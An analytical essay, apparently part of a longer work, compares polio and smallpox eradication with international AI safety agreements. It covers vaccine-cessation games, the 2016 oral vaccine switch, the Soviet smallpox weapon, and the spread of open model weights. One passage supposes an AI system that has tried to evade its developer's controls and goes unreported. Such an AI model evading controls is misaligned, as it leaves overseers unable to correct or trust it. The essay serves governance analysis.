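The WHO's main instrument is the International Health Regulations, the rules its members have agreed for diseases that cross borders. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the WHO's Director-General declared the spread of polio an international emergency under these rules on 5 May 2014 and asked a committee of experts to review it every three months. The committee met for the forty-sixth time in September 2026, and after twelve years the emergency no longer causes much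 alarm.

The declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations. Under these, a country with wild polio should declare a national emergency at the level of its head of state or government. It should make sure residents, and visitors who have stayed more than four weeks, receive a dose of vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before they travel abroad. Anyone who must leave urgently should get a dose by the time they depart. The country should give everyone vaccinated this way a certificate and stop residents who lack one from leaving by air, sea or road.

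The WHO cannot enforce any of this and relies on the infected country to restrict its own people. Other governments can add some pressure at their borders, and TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, British advice for travellers, notes that some countries ask for the certificate. But the inconvenience falls on travellers, and the people who decide whether vaccinators may enter a house in Kandahar or a village in Waziristan hardly notice it. The measure makes more sense as protection for everyone else than as a penalty, though the virus still gets through. In October 2025 it turned up in Hamburg's sewage, closely related to a sample from Kandahar two months earlier.

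Germany consequently joined Afghanistan and Pakistan on the WHO's list of countries infected with the wild virus. The list is meant to record where the virus is, not who is at fault, so being on it carries little shame. When the committee does assign blame, it does so gently, in the text of its statements. In March 2026 it praised the commitment of Pakistan's leaders before discussing the districts where campaigns were poor. It wrote that Afghanistan should "ideally" hold house-to-house campaigns across the country, but because these were not happening, it also advised the programme on how to get the most out of site-to-site campaigns.

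The committee had little choice, because if the WHO had condemned the Taliban and lost the campaigns they do permit, more children would have gone unvaccinated. WHO criticism works best on governments like Pakistan's, where a prime minister meets the delegations and can give orders to a health ministry, whereas a government that has already considered the matter and decided against it can wait the criticism out.

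### Small groups with a veto

An eradication campaign may be unable to finish if a few communities refuse vaccination. A programme that aims only to control a disease can manage without them, because if 5 per cent of people refuse, it still protects most of the others, and those who refuse carry most of the risk. When an eradication campaign needs a community in order to finish, that community can bargain, because its cooperation is worth far more to the campaign than vaccination is worth to the community. In June 2013, for example, the traditional authorities of North Waziristan, a Pakistani district on the Afghan border, announced a boycott of polio vaccination until their area got electricity.

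Leaders who refuse vaccination gain bargaining power as the campaign succeeds. While polio is common, refusing endangers many of their community's own children. Once a country has only a few dozen cases a year, the risk to any one child is very small, and parents have worse things to worry about. Meanwhile, the campaign has fewer places left to clear, and each matters more.

Donors can usually afford to meet one demand of this kind, but many groups can make one. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 100 to the donors and that twenty communities must all agree. If only one asks for 10, the donors should pay, because they still gain 90. If all twenty ask for 10, the bill is 200 and the donors give up, even though every community might have settled for 4, for a total of 80. No community can save the deal by lowering its own demand, because the other nineteen are still asking for 190. Donors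 who expect this have a reason to refuse even the first request, and they may then have to pay for an outbreak.

In most of the cases here, it would have been a mistake to treat refusal as an attempt at extortion. Magone writes that polio is repeatedly a means of political blackmail, but North Waziristan is the only clear example she gives. The Nigerian leaders asked for proof that the vaccine was safe and ended their refusal when they got it. Offering them money would probably have made things worse, since the emir already wanted to know the reason for "all this desperation". People who shoot vaccinators usually aren't trying to get something in return for stopping.

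Help with other diseases, like the polio programme's work on routine immunisation in Bihar, is less likely to encourage such demands if it comes before anyone makes a threat. It would also have addressed the emir's complaint about priorities. But it costs more and slows a campaign that is trying to reach the same children many times a year.

### Eradication or control

Magone concludes that the campaign should give up on eradication. She argues that no public-health measure ever gets the cooperation of 100 per cent of a population, so a goal that requires nearly that much will always end in confrontation. The harder outsiders push on polio, the more suspicious people become and the more useful refusal is to anyone who wants to show their power. She sees these troubles as inherent to eradication. She would rather the money went to treating patients and controlling diseases, where every dollar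 does some good even if the disease never disappears.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative replies that it expects controlling polio to cost more in the end than eradicating it. It also argues that control would be hard to run, because countries would struggle to recruit health workers and keep up their spending without the prospect of finishing. But Magone says that if the goal of eradication serves to keep the money coming, the campaign cannot risk finding out that it is failing.

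She has some support from inside the programme. In 2011 its Independent Monitoring Board, a panel of experts, criticised the programme for "excessive optimism" and "a pervading sense of 'nearly there'". The board said the programme had to judge, in each place, whether its strategy was working slowly and needed more money and time, or was failing and needed replacing. The delegation that visited Pakistan in July 2026 spoke of a historic opportunity and critical months, which sounds much like what the board was describing, although Pakistan's cases had fallen by a lot.

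The weak point in Magone's case is that low-level control is unstable. Klepac and colleagues describe how people without immunity accumulate in the years after a successful campaign, until the infection returns and causes a large outbreak. Congo-Brazzaville had recorded no cases since 2000 when the virus returned from abroad in 2010. By Magone's own account, it paralysed 431 people and killed 180 of them, mostly young adults. To avoid such outbreaks, a world that chose control would have to keep vaccination coverage high everywhere, including where vaccinators are now in danger.

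Nigeria is also evidence against her argument. When she wrote in 2014, polio was still endemic there and vaccinators were dying. Nigeria has since eliminated the wild virus, so refusal on that scale does not have to be permanent. But she could reply that twelve years later Afghanistan and Pakistan still have polio, and that Afghan cases are rising.

Control would have one clear advantage in those two countries. A programme that does not need to reach every child can pull its vaccinators out of a district when people start shooting at them, and return later with measles vaccine as well. This is much harder for the eradication campaign, because the virus can keep spreading in the district while vaccinators are away. Whether that advantage outweighs the risk of large outbreaks elsewhere depends on how likely the campaign is to finish, and the evidence on that is poor. Pakistan's recent record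 suggests that it could eliminate the virus if Afghanistan did. The outcome in Afghanistan depends largely on whether the government lets vaccinators go door to door again, and neither side in the dispute can make it do so.

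## How the result is protected after the last case

Even if Afghanistan and Pakistan ended their last wild polio infections, the disease could come back, because the vaccine most poor countries use is a live poliovirus. Every country would have to act together again to stop using that vaccine. The smallpox vaccine cannot turn into smallpox, but two governments still keep the smallpox virus in laboratories.

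### A vaccine that can restart the disease

Oral polio vaccine contains weakened poliovirus, which multiplies in a child's gut and can pass to other children. This spread immunises some children whom vaccinators never reached. But the weakened virus is genetically unstable, and occasionally it regains its strength within weeks and paralyses a vaccinated child. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) estimates that the older, three-type vaccine caused 200 to 400 such cases a year.

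The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can also regain its strength as it passes from child to child, becoming a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus as dangerous as the wild kind. This happens mostly where too few children are vaccinated, because the virus can keep spreading instead of soon running out of hosts. The oral vaccine can end such an outbreak, but it can also start another if the response misses too many children.

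The injected vaccine contains killed virus, so it cannot cause polio or spread. It protects people against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus multiplying in the gut, so the virus can still spread unnoticed among vaccinated people. The injected vaccine also costs more than the oral one.

### Why no country wants to stop first

Barrett's *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* models what happens after eradication as a game in which each country can keep the live vaccine, use the killed one, or stop vaccinating. Only stopping brings the eradication dividend, but it also exposes a country to risks that depend on what other countries choose.

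In an invented example, ten countries have all eliminated wild polio. The live vaccine costs each country 2 units a year, including the harm to the few children it paralyses, and the killed vaccine costs 5. A country that stops vaccinating pays nothing for vaccine, but it faces an expected outbreak cost of 1 unit for each other country still using the live vaccine. For simplicity, either vaccine fully protects the country that uses it.

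If the other nine countries use the live vaccine, a country loses 9 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so it continues. If the other nine have stopped, it can stop too and lose nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and all ten countries prefer the second. This is a coordination game, and an easier one than eliminating the disease, because countries only have to stop at the same time, without having to reach remote villages or win over hostile districts.

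One straggler would not undo the agreement, because each of the other nine countries would expect to lose 1, less than the 2 it would lose by going back to the live vaccine. With three stragglers, each of the other seven would expect to lose 3, so it would lose less by going back. Each country that went back would raise the risk for the rest, until all ten were using the live vaccine again.

Once every country has stopped vaccinating, a country has reason to start again if the remaining risk would cost it more than its cheapest form of protection. That risk never falls to zero. A few people with rare immune disorders can shed polio vaccine virus for years, and laboratories and vaccine factories hold live virus that could escape or be released deliberately.

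Suppose one of the ten countries has crowded cities and poor sewers, and estimates its remaining risk at 3 a year. It would rather pay 2 for the live vaccine than stop, which would cost the other nine countries a total of 9. Announcing a common date would not change its decision. But the killed vaccine costs only 3 more than the live one, so the other countries could pay it slightly more than 3 to switch and still be much better off.

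Rich countries will probably choose the killed vaccine without any payment. *Potential Future Use, Costs, and Value of Poliovirus Vaccines* gives several reasons, including its expectation that these countries will keep live virus for research and for making the killed vaccine. If poor countries also use the killed vaccine for longer as a precaution against escapes, pressure to make it cheaply may move production to them or their neighbours, which could make escapes more likely. An escape there would also do more damage.

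In 2004 Barrett estimated that ending polio vaccination would save the world about $1.5 billion a year, which has a present value of $50 billion at his discount rate of 3 per cent. That figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that vaccination ends. Using the killed vaccine in 38 countries would alone cost an estimated sum of up to $500 million a year, or up to a third of the saving.

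Whether governments help to eradicate a disease also depends on what they expect to happen afterwards, a link that Sicuri and colleagues draw from Barrett's model. In the earlier example, the government of the last country with a disease compared paying 240 dollars per head once to eliminate it with paying 155.50 dollars in every period to live with it. If the government expected to keep vaccinating at the same level after eradication, it would pay 240 dollars in every period. Elimination would then cost more than living with the disease, however much weight the government gave to future costs.

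### The 2016 switch

Governments have already tried jointly withdrawing one part of the oral polio vaccine. Wild type 2 poliovirus disappeared in 1999, but the vaccine contained a weakened type 2 virus for another 17 years. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes more than 90 per cent of the cases from circulating vaccine-derived strains to this component. Between January 2010 and April 2016, circulating strains derived from it caused 318 recorded cases in 15 countries. By then the component appeared to be doing more harm than good, so governments agreed to replace the three-type vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3.

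The target date had mattered little in the smallpox campaign, but it was essential here because any country that stopped early would have been exposed to its neighbours' vaccine virus. The WHO's advisers would set a definite date only when no persistent vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak had occurred for at least six months and countries had met a list of other conditions (WHO, 2015). In April 2015 they judged that progress was on track and told every country to plan firmly for April 2016, though they kept open the possibility of a delay.

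The switch took two weeks and covered 155 countries and territories, though Egypt needed until May because it was fighting an outbreak. The plan also required 126 countries to add at least one dose of killed vaccine to their routine programmes, so that children would have some protection against paralysis from type 2 poliovirus. The WHO asked monitors to visit every vaccine store and a tenth of the health facilities most likely to have old vaccine left, and to remove any they found.

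Countries coordinated the switch remarkably well. In *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, Roland Sutter, then on the WHO's polio staff, called it a major achievement because so many countries had changed vaccines so quickly. But the purpose was to end type 2 polio, and the early results on that were misleading.

For two years, only four countries had type 2 outbreaks with recorded cases. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. Meanwhile, every newborn added to the number of people whose intestines had never been exposed to a type 2 virus. Cases rose from 84 in seven countries in the third year to 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and passed 1,000 in the fifth.

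By April 2024, vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. Type 2 paralyses about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so these cases imply more than six million infections.

In 2023 GPEI commissioned a formal evaluation from Natalia Molodecky, a consultant, and Sutter, who had left the WHO. They concluded that "the switch was a failure". The draft that GPEI (2024) published for comment in April had called it an "unqualified failure". Since Sutter had publicly praised the switch, his change of mind makes the verdict more convincing. The evaluators blame the response to outbreaks more than the decision to withdraw the vaccine, and Sutter's earlier role is a reason for some caution about that explanation.

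The withdrawal did prevent some paralysis. GPEI attributes to type 2 up to 38 per cent of the cases in which the vaccine directly caused paralysis. With 200 to 400 such cases a year, as given above, the withdrawal prevented at most about 150 a year, or 1,200 over eight years. If outbreaks had continued at the rate of 2010 to 2016, they would have caused about 400 cases in the same period, roughly 2,900 fewer than they did. On these figures, the switch led to more paralysis than it prevented. The comparison is rough, because outbreaks might have become more common anyway as countries held fewer preventive campaigns.

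### How the outbreaks outran the response

The switch failed without any government needing to cheat. Leftover vaccine was an obvious possible cause, since most countries checked fewer than 30 per cent of their local health facilities and some still had the old vaccine more than three months later. An annex to the draft, also published by GPEI (2024), called the failure to destroy it "KEY to overall failure". The final report is more cautious. Nearly every new strain appeared in or near a place where health workers had recently and deliberately used type 2 vaccine to fight an outbreak. The main exception may be Pakistan, where an old batch could have started an outbreak in 2019. That outbreak and others in Pakistan and Afghanistan lasted two years and caused more than 500 cases.

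Officials had kept a stockpile of live type 2 oral vaccine for emergencies, because the killed vaccine is poor at stopping transmission. A large, quick campaign with the live vaccine could end an outbreak before many unprotected children caught the vaccine virus, but a small or late one could fail to end it and start another. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 vaccine-derived type 2 strains in eight years, 22 of which came from vaccine used inside the country. It stopped about 70 per cent of the 26, but new ones kept appearing.

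Molodecky and Sutter measured how the response fell short in the fourth year, when the outbreaks spread out of control. They found 42 per cent of detections in provinces that had not been included in the country's recent campaigns, even though it had held at least two elsewhere. Another 26 per cent came from provinces where at least two recent campaigns had failed to stop the virus. After 44 per cent of detections, more than three months passed between GPEI's headquarters learning of the virus and the next campaign in that province. (A single detection can count as both late and badly targeted.)

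Part of the delay came from countries that had heard how risky the old type 2 oral vaccine was and preferred to wait for a new one. Manufacturers were developing a more stable version that was less likely to start new outbreaks. When it arrived in 2021, there was too little of it. Waiting looked prudent to each government, but the virus kept spreading to neighbouring countries in the meantime.

Success against the wild poliovirus weakened some defences. Nigeria ran fewer preventive campaigns after recording its last wild case in 2016, so it lost some of its ability to respond. Health workers tended to treat vaccine-derived strains as less urgent than wild ones, although both spread and paralyse in the same way. One vaccine-derived strain that emerged in Nigeria in July 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries.

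Molodecky and Sutter argue that the whole history would look different if Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had stopped their first outbreaks as Pakistan and Syria did. That is plausible, but it makes the plan look fragile, because it depended on every country with an outbreak responding well during the first two or three years. The switch had solved the problem of getting countries to stop together but created another weakest-link problem, since the slowest response could undo the result for everyone.

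### Withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine

GPEI still intends to withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3. A second failure would probably be worse, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter therefore recommend waiting until an independent commission has confirmed that wild polio is gone and that no vaccine-derived outbreak of any type has lasted more than six months. They also want GPEI to define failure and plan its response in advance, which it had not done in 2016. In 2024 they thought meeting the conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort.

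In 2026, ten years after the switch, the conditions are still unmet. Vaccine-derived strains continue to circulate, and so does wild polio.

Their most surprising proposal is to consider withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific and ending with Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean. The first regions to stop would be exposed to live virus from the others, which is the risk that stopping together is meant to avoid. But these regions start with a lower risk of outbreaks, whereas every country in the invented game faced the same danger. A trial there could reveal mistakes while they were still small, though it would give less warning about problems in the places where the 2016 switch failed, which would stop last.

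### The two remaining smallpox collections

After smallpox disappeared, the WHO had to persuade laboratories to give up the virus. It asked them to destroy their samples or send them to an approved centre, but it could not search a laboratory that did not declare its samples. An accident in 1978 helped the WHO persuade them. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died. By 1984 the only declared collections were in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk.

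Even an honest government could not be certain that its declaration was complete. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom on a government research campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The United States had told the WHO in good faith that its only samples were in Atlanta.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a 1999 date for destroying both collections of smallpox virus. As the date approached, the American government decided to keep its own, partly because it suspected that other states held undeclared virus. The assembly has since repeatedly postponed destruction to allow research on vaccines, drugs and tests, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts.

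The negotiations over destroying the smallpox virus have sometimes been very difficult. In 2006 the Thai chairman of a working group said that its members had met "inside the room, outside the room, in front of the elevator", and even in the restroom, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They considered a destruction date of 2010 but postponed the decision. In 2011 the assembly put off setting a date for another three years, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). The United States had asked for five years, according to KFF, an American health-policy organisation. Russia also wanted to keep the virus, while Iran led the countries that wanted it destroyed.

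Supporters of keeping the virus say that researchers need it in case smallpox returns through an accident or an attack. Their case has weakened as the research has progressed. PHM, a health campaign group that favours destroying the virus, cites a 2019 finding by the WHO's own advisory committee that developing safer vaccines required no studies with live virus beyond those already approved. That finding did not settle whether other research, such as work on drugs, still needed live virus.

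Destroying the two declared collections of smallpox virus would remove the risk that either one leaks. It would not reveal a hidden collection, and a government that believes a rival has one will be reluctant to give up its own. But the declared collections also make hidden ones easier to excuse. If no state were allowed to hold the virus, finding any would be good evidence of a violation.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

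The suspicion had a basis in fact. While the Soviet Union was supplying most of the vaccine for the eradication campaign, its military was maintaining smallpox as a weapon. In 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. It then expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The work on smallpox continued after the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated.

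The convention had no inspectors to discover this. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the extent of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an illegal biological weapons programme. Much of the public evidence about the smallpox work still comes from former participants, and outsiders have not been able to confirm everything Alibek said about its scale, although its existence is much better established than its details.

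The Soviet government had also concealed an outbreak. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. Local authorities contained the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. Moscow did not tell the WHO, even though the Soviet Union was a leading sponsor of the eradication campaign, which asked every other country to report outbreaks. The outbreak became widely known abroad only in 2002. A retired Soviet general said it had come from a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, but other former officials disputed this.

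From a narrow military point of view, the Soviet Union could consistently support eradication and keep its smallpox weapon. Eradication spared it imported cases and brought it prestige. It also led other countries to stop vaccinating, which made the hidden virus more dangerous to them. The Soviet Union therefore had an incentive to do both, even if its leaders did not propose eradication in 1958 for this reason. Many of the Soviet doctors in the campaign probably knew nothing about the weapon.

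### Why fading immunity rewards whoever keeps the virus

If smallpox had been released in a well-vaccinated country in the 1960s, most people would have been immune, and health workers could probably have contained it. Countries then stopped vaccinating. Tanne points out in *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* that by 2005 many people had no immunity to the disease, which kills between a quarter and a third of those it infects. Most people alive today were born after routine vaccination ended. If a government had kept the virus, it would have become a greater threat without the government doing anything more.

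Destroying a stock is therefore a different kind of choice from eliminating a disease. Suppose two rival states each hold the virus and neither can check on the other. If both destroy it, each scores 0. If one secretly keeps it, that state gains 3 in military advantage and the other loses 5. If both keep it, each loses 1 through fear and the risk of accidents. Each state does better by keeping the virus, whatever the other does, so both keep it, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a state that is sure its rival will destroy the virus still gains 3 by keeping its own.

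The military advantage may be smaller than the numbers imply. Smallpox could spread back to the country that released it, and a government that used it could expect severe retaliation. No state is known to have used smallpox as a weapon since eradication. But a government can value a weapon as a threat or as insurance without planning to use it, and its rivals still have to prepare. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population and resumed vaccinating soldiers, giving up some of the savings from eradication.

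The Soviet case differs from the earlier failures in the smallpox campaign. India lacked skills that outsiders could supply, and Somalia, though it hid its outbreak, still gained from ending the disease. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home decades before and had excellent laboratories. It lacked neither money nor expertise, so more of either would not have persuaded it to give up its smallpox weapon. Each country that stopped vaccinating increased what the Soviet Union stood to gain by cheating. Secret AI development could offer a state a similar advantage over rivals that had stopped theirs.

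The weapon was also much harder to detect than a concealed outbreak, because a stored virus makes nobody ill until it escapes or someone releases it. The international commissions that certified eradication had no way to search a closed military laboratory.

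## Which parts of AI safety depend on the least careful actor

A hidden stock of smallpox virus endangered every country, including those that had met all the campaign's requirements. Proposals for a worldwide AI agreement usually assume that a dangerous AI system built anywhere would also endanger every country. Some parts of AI safety may depend on the least careful actor in this way, but others work more like vaccine research, where one good laboratory can be enough, or like a common fund, where every contribution helps.

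*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, draws this distinction. It treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread across borders. It classes breakthroughs in safety techniques as best-shot goods, and common standards for testing AI systems as goods that need everyone's combined effort. The classification is brief, and each part depends on assumptions that may not hold.

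### Building a dangerous system

The comparison with disease fits best for the decision not to build a dangerous system at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty against building one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. If they are right, a single developer who built one could undo the restraint of all the others.

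The view that AI safety depends on the least careful developer assumes that a single system could cause catastrophic harm and that the rest of the world could not contain it. Scher and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even if defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack computer networks that nobody has secured yet. But if defenders with good AI systems could usually limit the damage, a careless developer would cause accidents rather than a catastrophe, and each careful developer would reduce the total harm.

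Even if one failure is enough to cause a global disaster, the more careful developers still affect the total risk. Suppose ten developers each build a system that might cause such a disaster. The chance is 1 per cent for each of nine developers and 10 per cent for a careless tenth. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 18 per cent. It falls to just under 10 per cent if the tenth developer becomes as careful as the rest, and to 10 per cent if the nine careful developers stop building and the tenth carries on. The nine can therefore reduce the risk a lot without the tenth, unlike nine countries in an eradication campaign.

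The comparison with disease is exact only if a holdout is almost certain to cause a disaster. Scher and colleagues cite a book that makes this claim about superintelligence built with anything like present methods. But they also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their treaty. At that level of risk, partial restraint is well worth having.

Partial restraint also delays AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. How long an agreement works therefore depends on the most capable developer outside it, whereas the last country with a disease is often one of the least capable.

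### Publishing and stealing model weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights of what are called open-weight models.

Withholding dangerous model weights is close to a pure weakest-link good. What a criminal can download depends on the most capable model that anyone has released, so one release is enough to make it available despite every other developer's caution. A release is also permanent, because nobody can collect every copy of a file that people around the world have downloaded. The WHO could ask laboratories to give up their smallpox samples because few laboratories had any.

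This reasoning assumes that the released model helps attackers more than defenders. *Open-weight models*, by the American research group Epoch AI, describes a case from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not reached users. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes faster and using the same model to look for flaws themselves. A model that helped people make biological weapons would probably be worse, because nobody can protect a population from such weapons in the few days it takes to update software. The American government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models.

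The risk of theft also depends on the least careful developer, but only among those whose models are worth stealing. A thief who wants a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, needs only one and can choose the company with the worst security. Better security at a company with a much weaker model does little to reduce this risk. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Only the highest levels are meant to stop a state.

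If people can freely download a model that is three months behind the frontier, a thief who steals the best released model gets only about three months ahead of everyone else. Stealing a stronger model that a company has not released could put the thief much further ahead.

### Safety research and incident reports

Blomquist and colleagues give two examples of best-shot research: techniques that make AI systems more robust, and methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once one laboratory succeeds, the others can use its result. The freeze-dried smallpox vaccine could be shared in the same way, but health workers still had to get it to people in every endemic country. Similarly, developers have to adopt a safety technique before it protects anyone. If one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster, a best-shot discovery can still fail to prevent it because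 the least careful developer ignores the discovery.

The discoverer also has to be willing to share. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. Better tools for seeing how a model works, for example, may help its developer both supervise and improve it, so a government may not want a rival to have them. Testing procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output are easier to share because they add less to what a system can do. Research on making very capable systems do what their developers intend is harder to separate from work that increases capability, but it may produce the technique a careless rival most needs.

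Incident reporting is mostly a summation good. If nine out of ten developers report their accidents and near misses, all ten can learn from those reports, and any from the tenth would add to the total. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a plan to bring outside evaluators into the company and have them report incidents. The plan would be useful even if no competitor copied it.

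One developer's silence matters more if the reports are supposed to raise an alarm. If only one of ten companies has a system that has tried to evade its controls, and that company doesn't report it, the other nine companies' reports won't reveal the attempt. Somalia's second hospital register did this kind of harm, because the smallpox campaign needed to know about every remaining case.

Common testing standards can also stop being a summation good. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. If moving is easy, the least careful developers are limited only by the weakest rules in any country, however many other countries have agreed on a good standard.

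### Who has to take part

Only countries where smallpox was endemic had to eliminate it. By the same reasoning, an agreement not to build dangerous AI needs to include the states and companies that can build it or soon could. Most countries use AI that others have developed.

In late 2026, the group leading AI development is still small. Chatham House, a London research institute, says the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could make it sound like everyone's responsibility, and so weaken the accountability of the few who create most of the risk.

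The chips come from even fewer places. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. An agreement can therefore need a member that makes an essential component but builds no frontier models. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it awkward to include in a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

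### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how fast frontier capability spreads. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at skills useful for computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

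| Source | Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
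| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers prepare their models for public test questions. Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. So three months probably underestimates the lag behind the real frontier, but even the longest lag in the table is less than a year.

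Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese model, so a halt by American companies alone might now gain less time than the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated. It might also gain more time than the table implies. Matching an existing system is usually easier than being the first to surpass it, and developers who are catching up would have fewer new methods and products to study once the leaders stopped.

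The lag is also how long people who could never build such a model must wait to use one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November 2026, anyone with suitable hardware could run a model about as good as the best closed one of two months earlier. An agreement among builders that allowed such releases could still limit the most capable systems, but it could do much less to prevent misuse.

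### More possible holdouts each year

A successful eradication campaign has fewer places to deal with each year, while the number of developers able to reach a given level of AI capability keeps growing because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. Better algorithms alone would lower the cost of matching that model to about $110 million in two years and $4 million in five. Thousands of companies could then afford to train a model that few can afford to train today.

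Progress in algorithms has become even more important since Belfield wrote in 2024. He assumed that computing power would continue to drive progress, and he conceded that his proposals would be less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They would have fallen below the threshold above which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report models.

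This is a problem for proposed treaties, most of which set a limit on computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The threshold affects who has to take part, since a lower one covers more developers. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer will not need approval.

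Treaty members could keep lowering the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal in which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. But each reduction would add developers to watch, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. They note that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

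The growing number of developers matters most if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some systems may instead be dangerous because they are far ahead of everyone else's defences. In that case, the developers to watch would be those at the frontier. They could remain few, since computing power is still, in Kaplan's view, perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if the danger begins at a fixed level, delay makes an agreement harder. The smallpox programme could wait years for Ethiopia while other countries cleared the disease, whereas a slow AI agreement would have more developers outside it than when it began.

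### Universal membership, a core or a club

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Universal membership would leave careless developers no country outside the agreement to move to. It would also give a say to poorer countries. Blomquist and colleagues explain that these countries fear safety rules could slow their development.

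The UN usually works by consensus, and Chatham House warns that consensus talks can sink to the lowest common denominator. The least willing state then limits what the agreement can require of everyone, including the few states whose restraint matters most. A unanimous vote can also commit states to very little, as the World Health Assembly's 1959 vote for smallpox eradication did.

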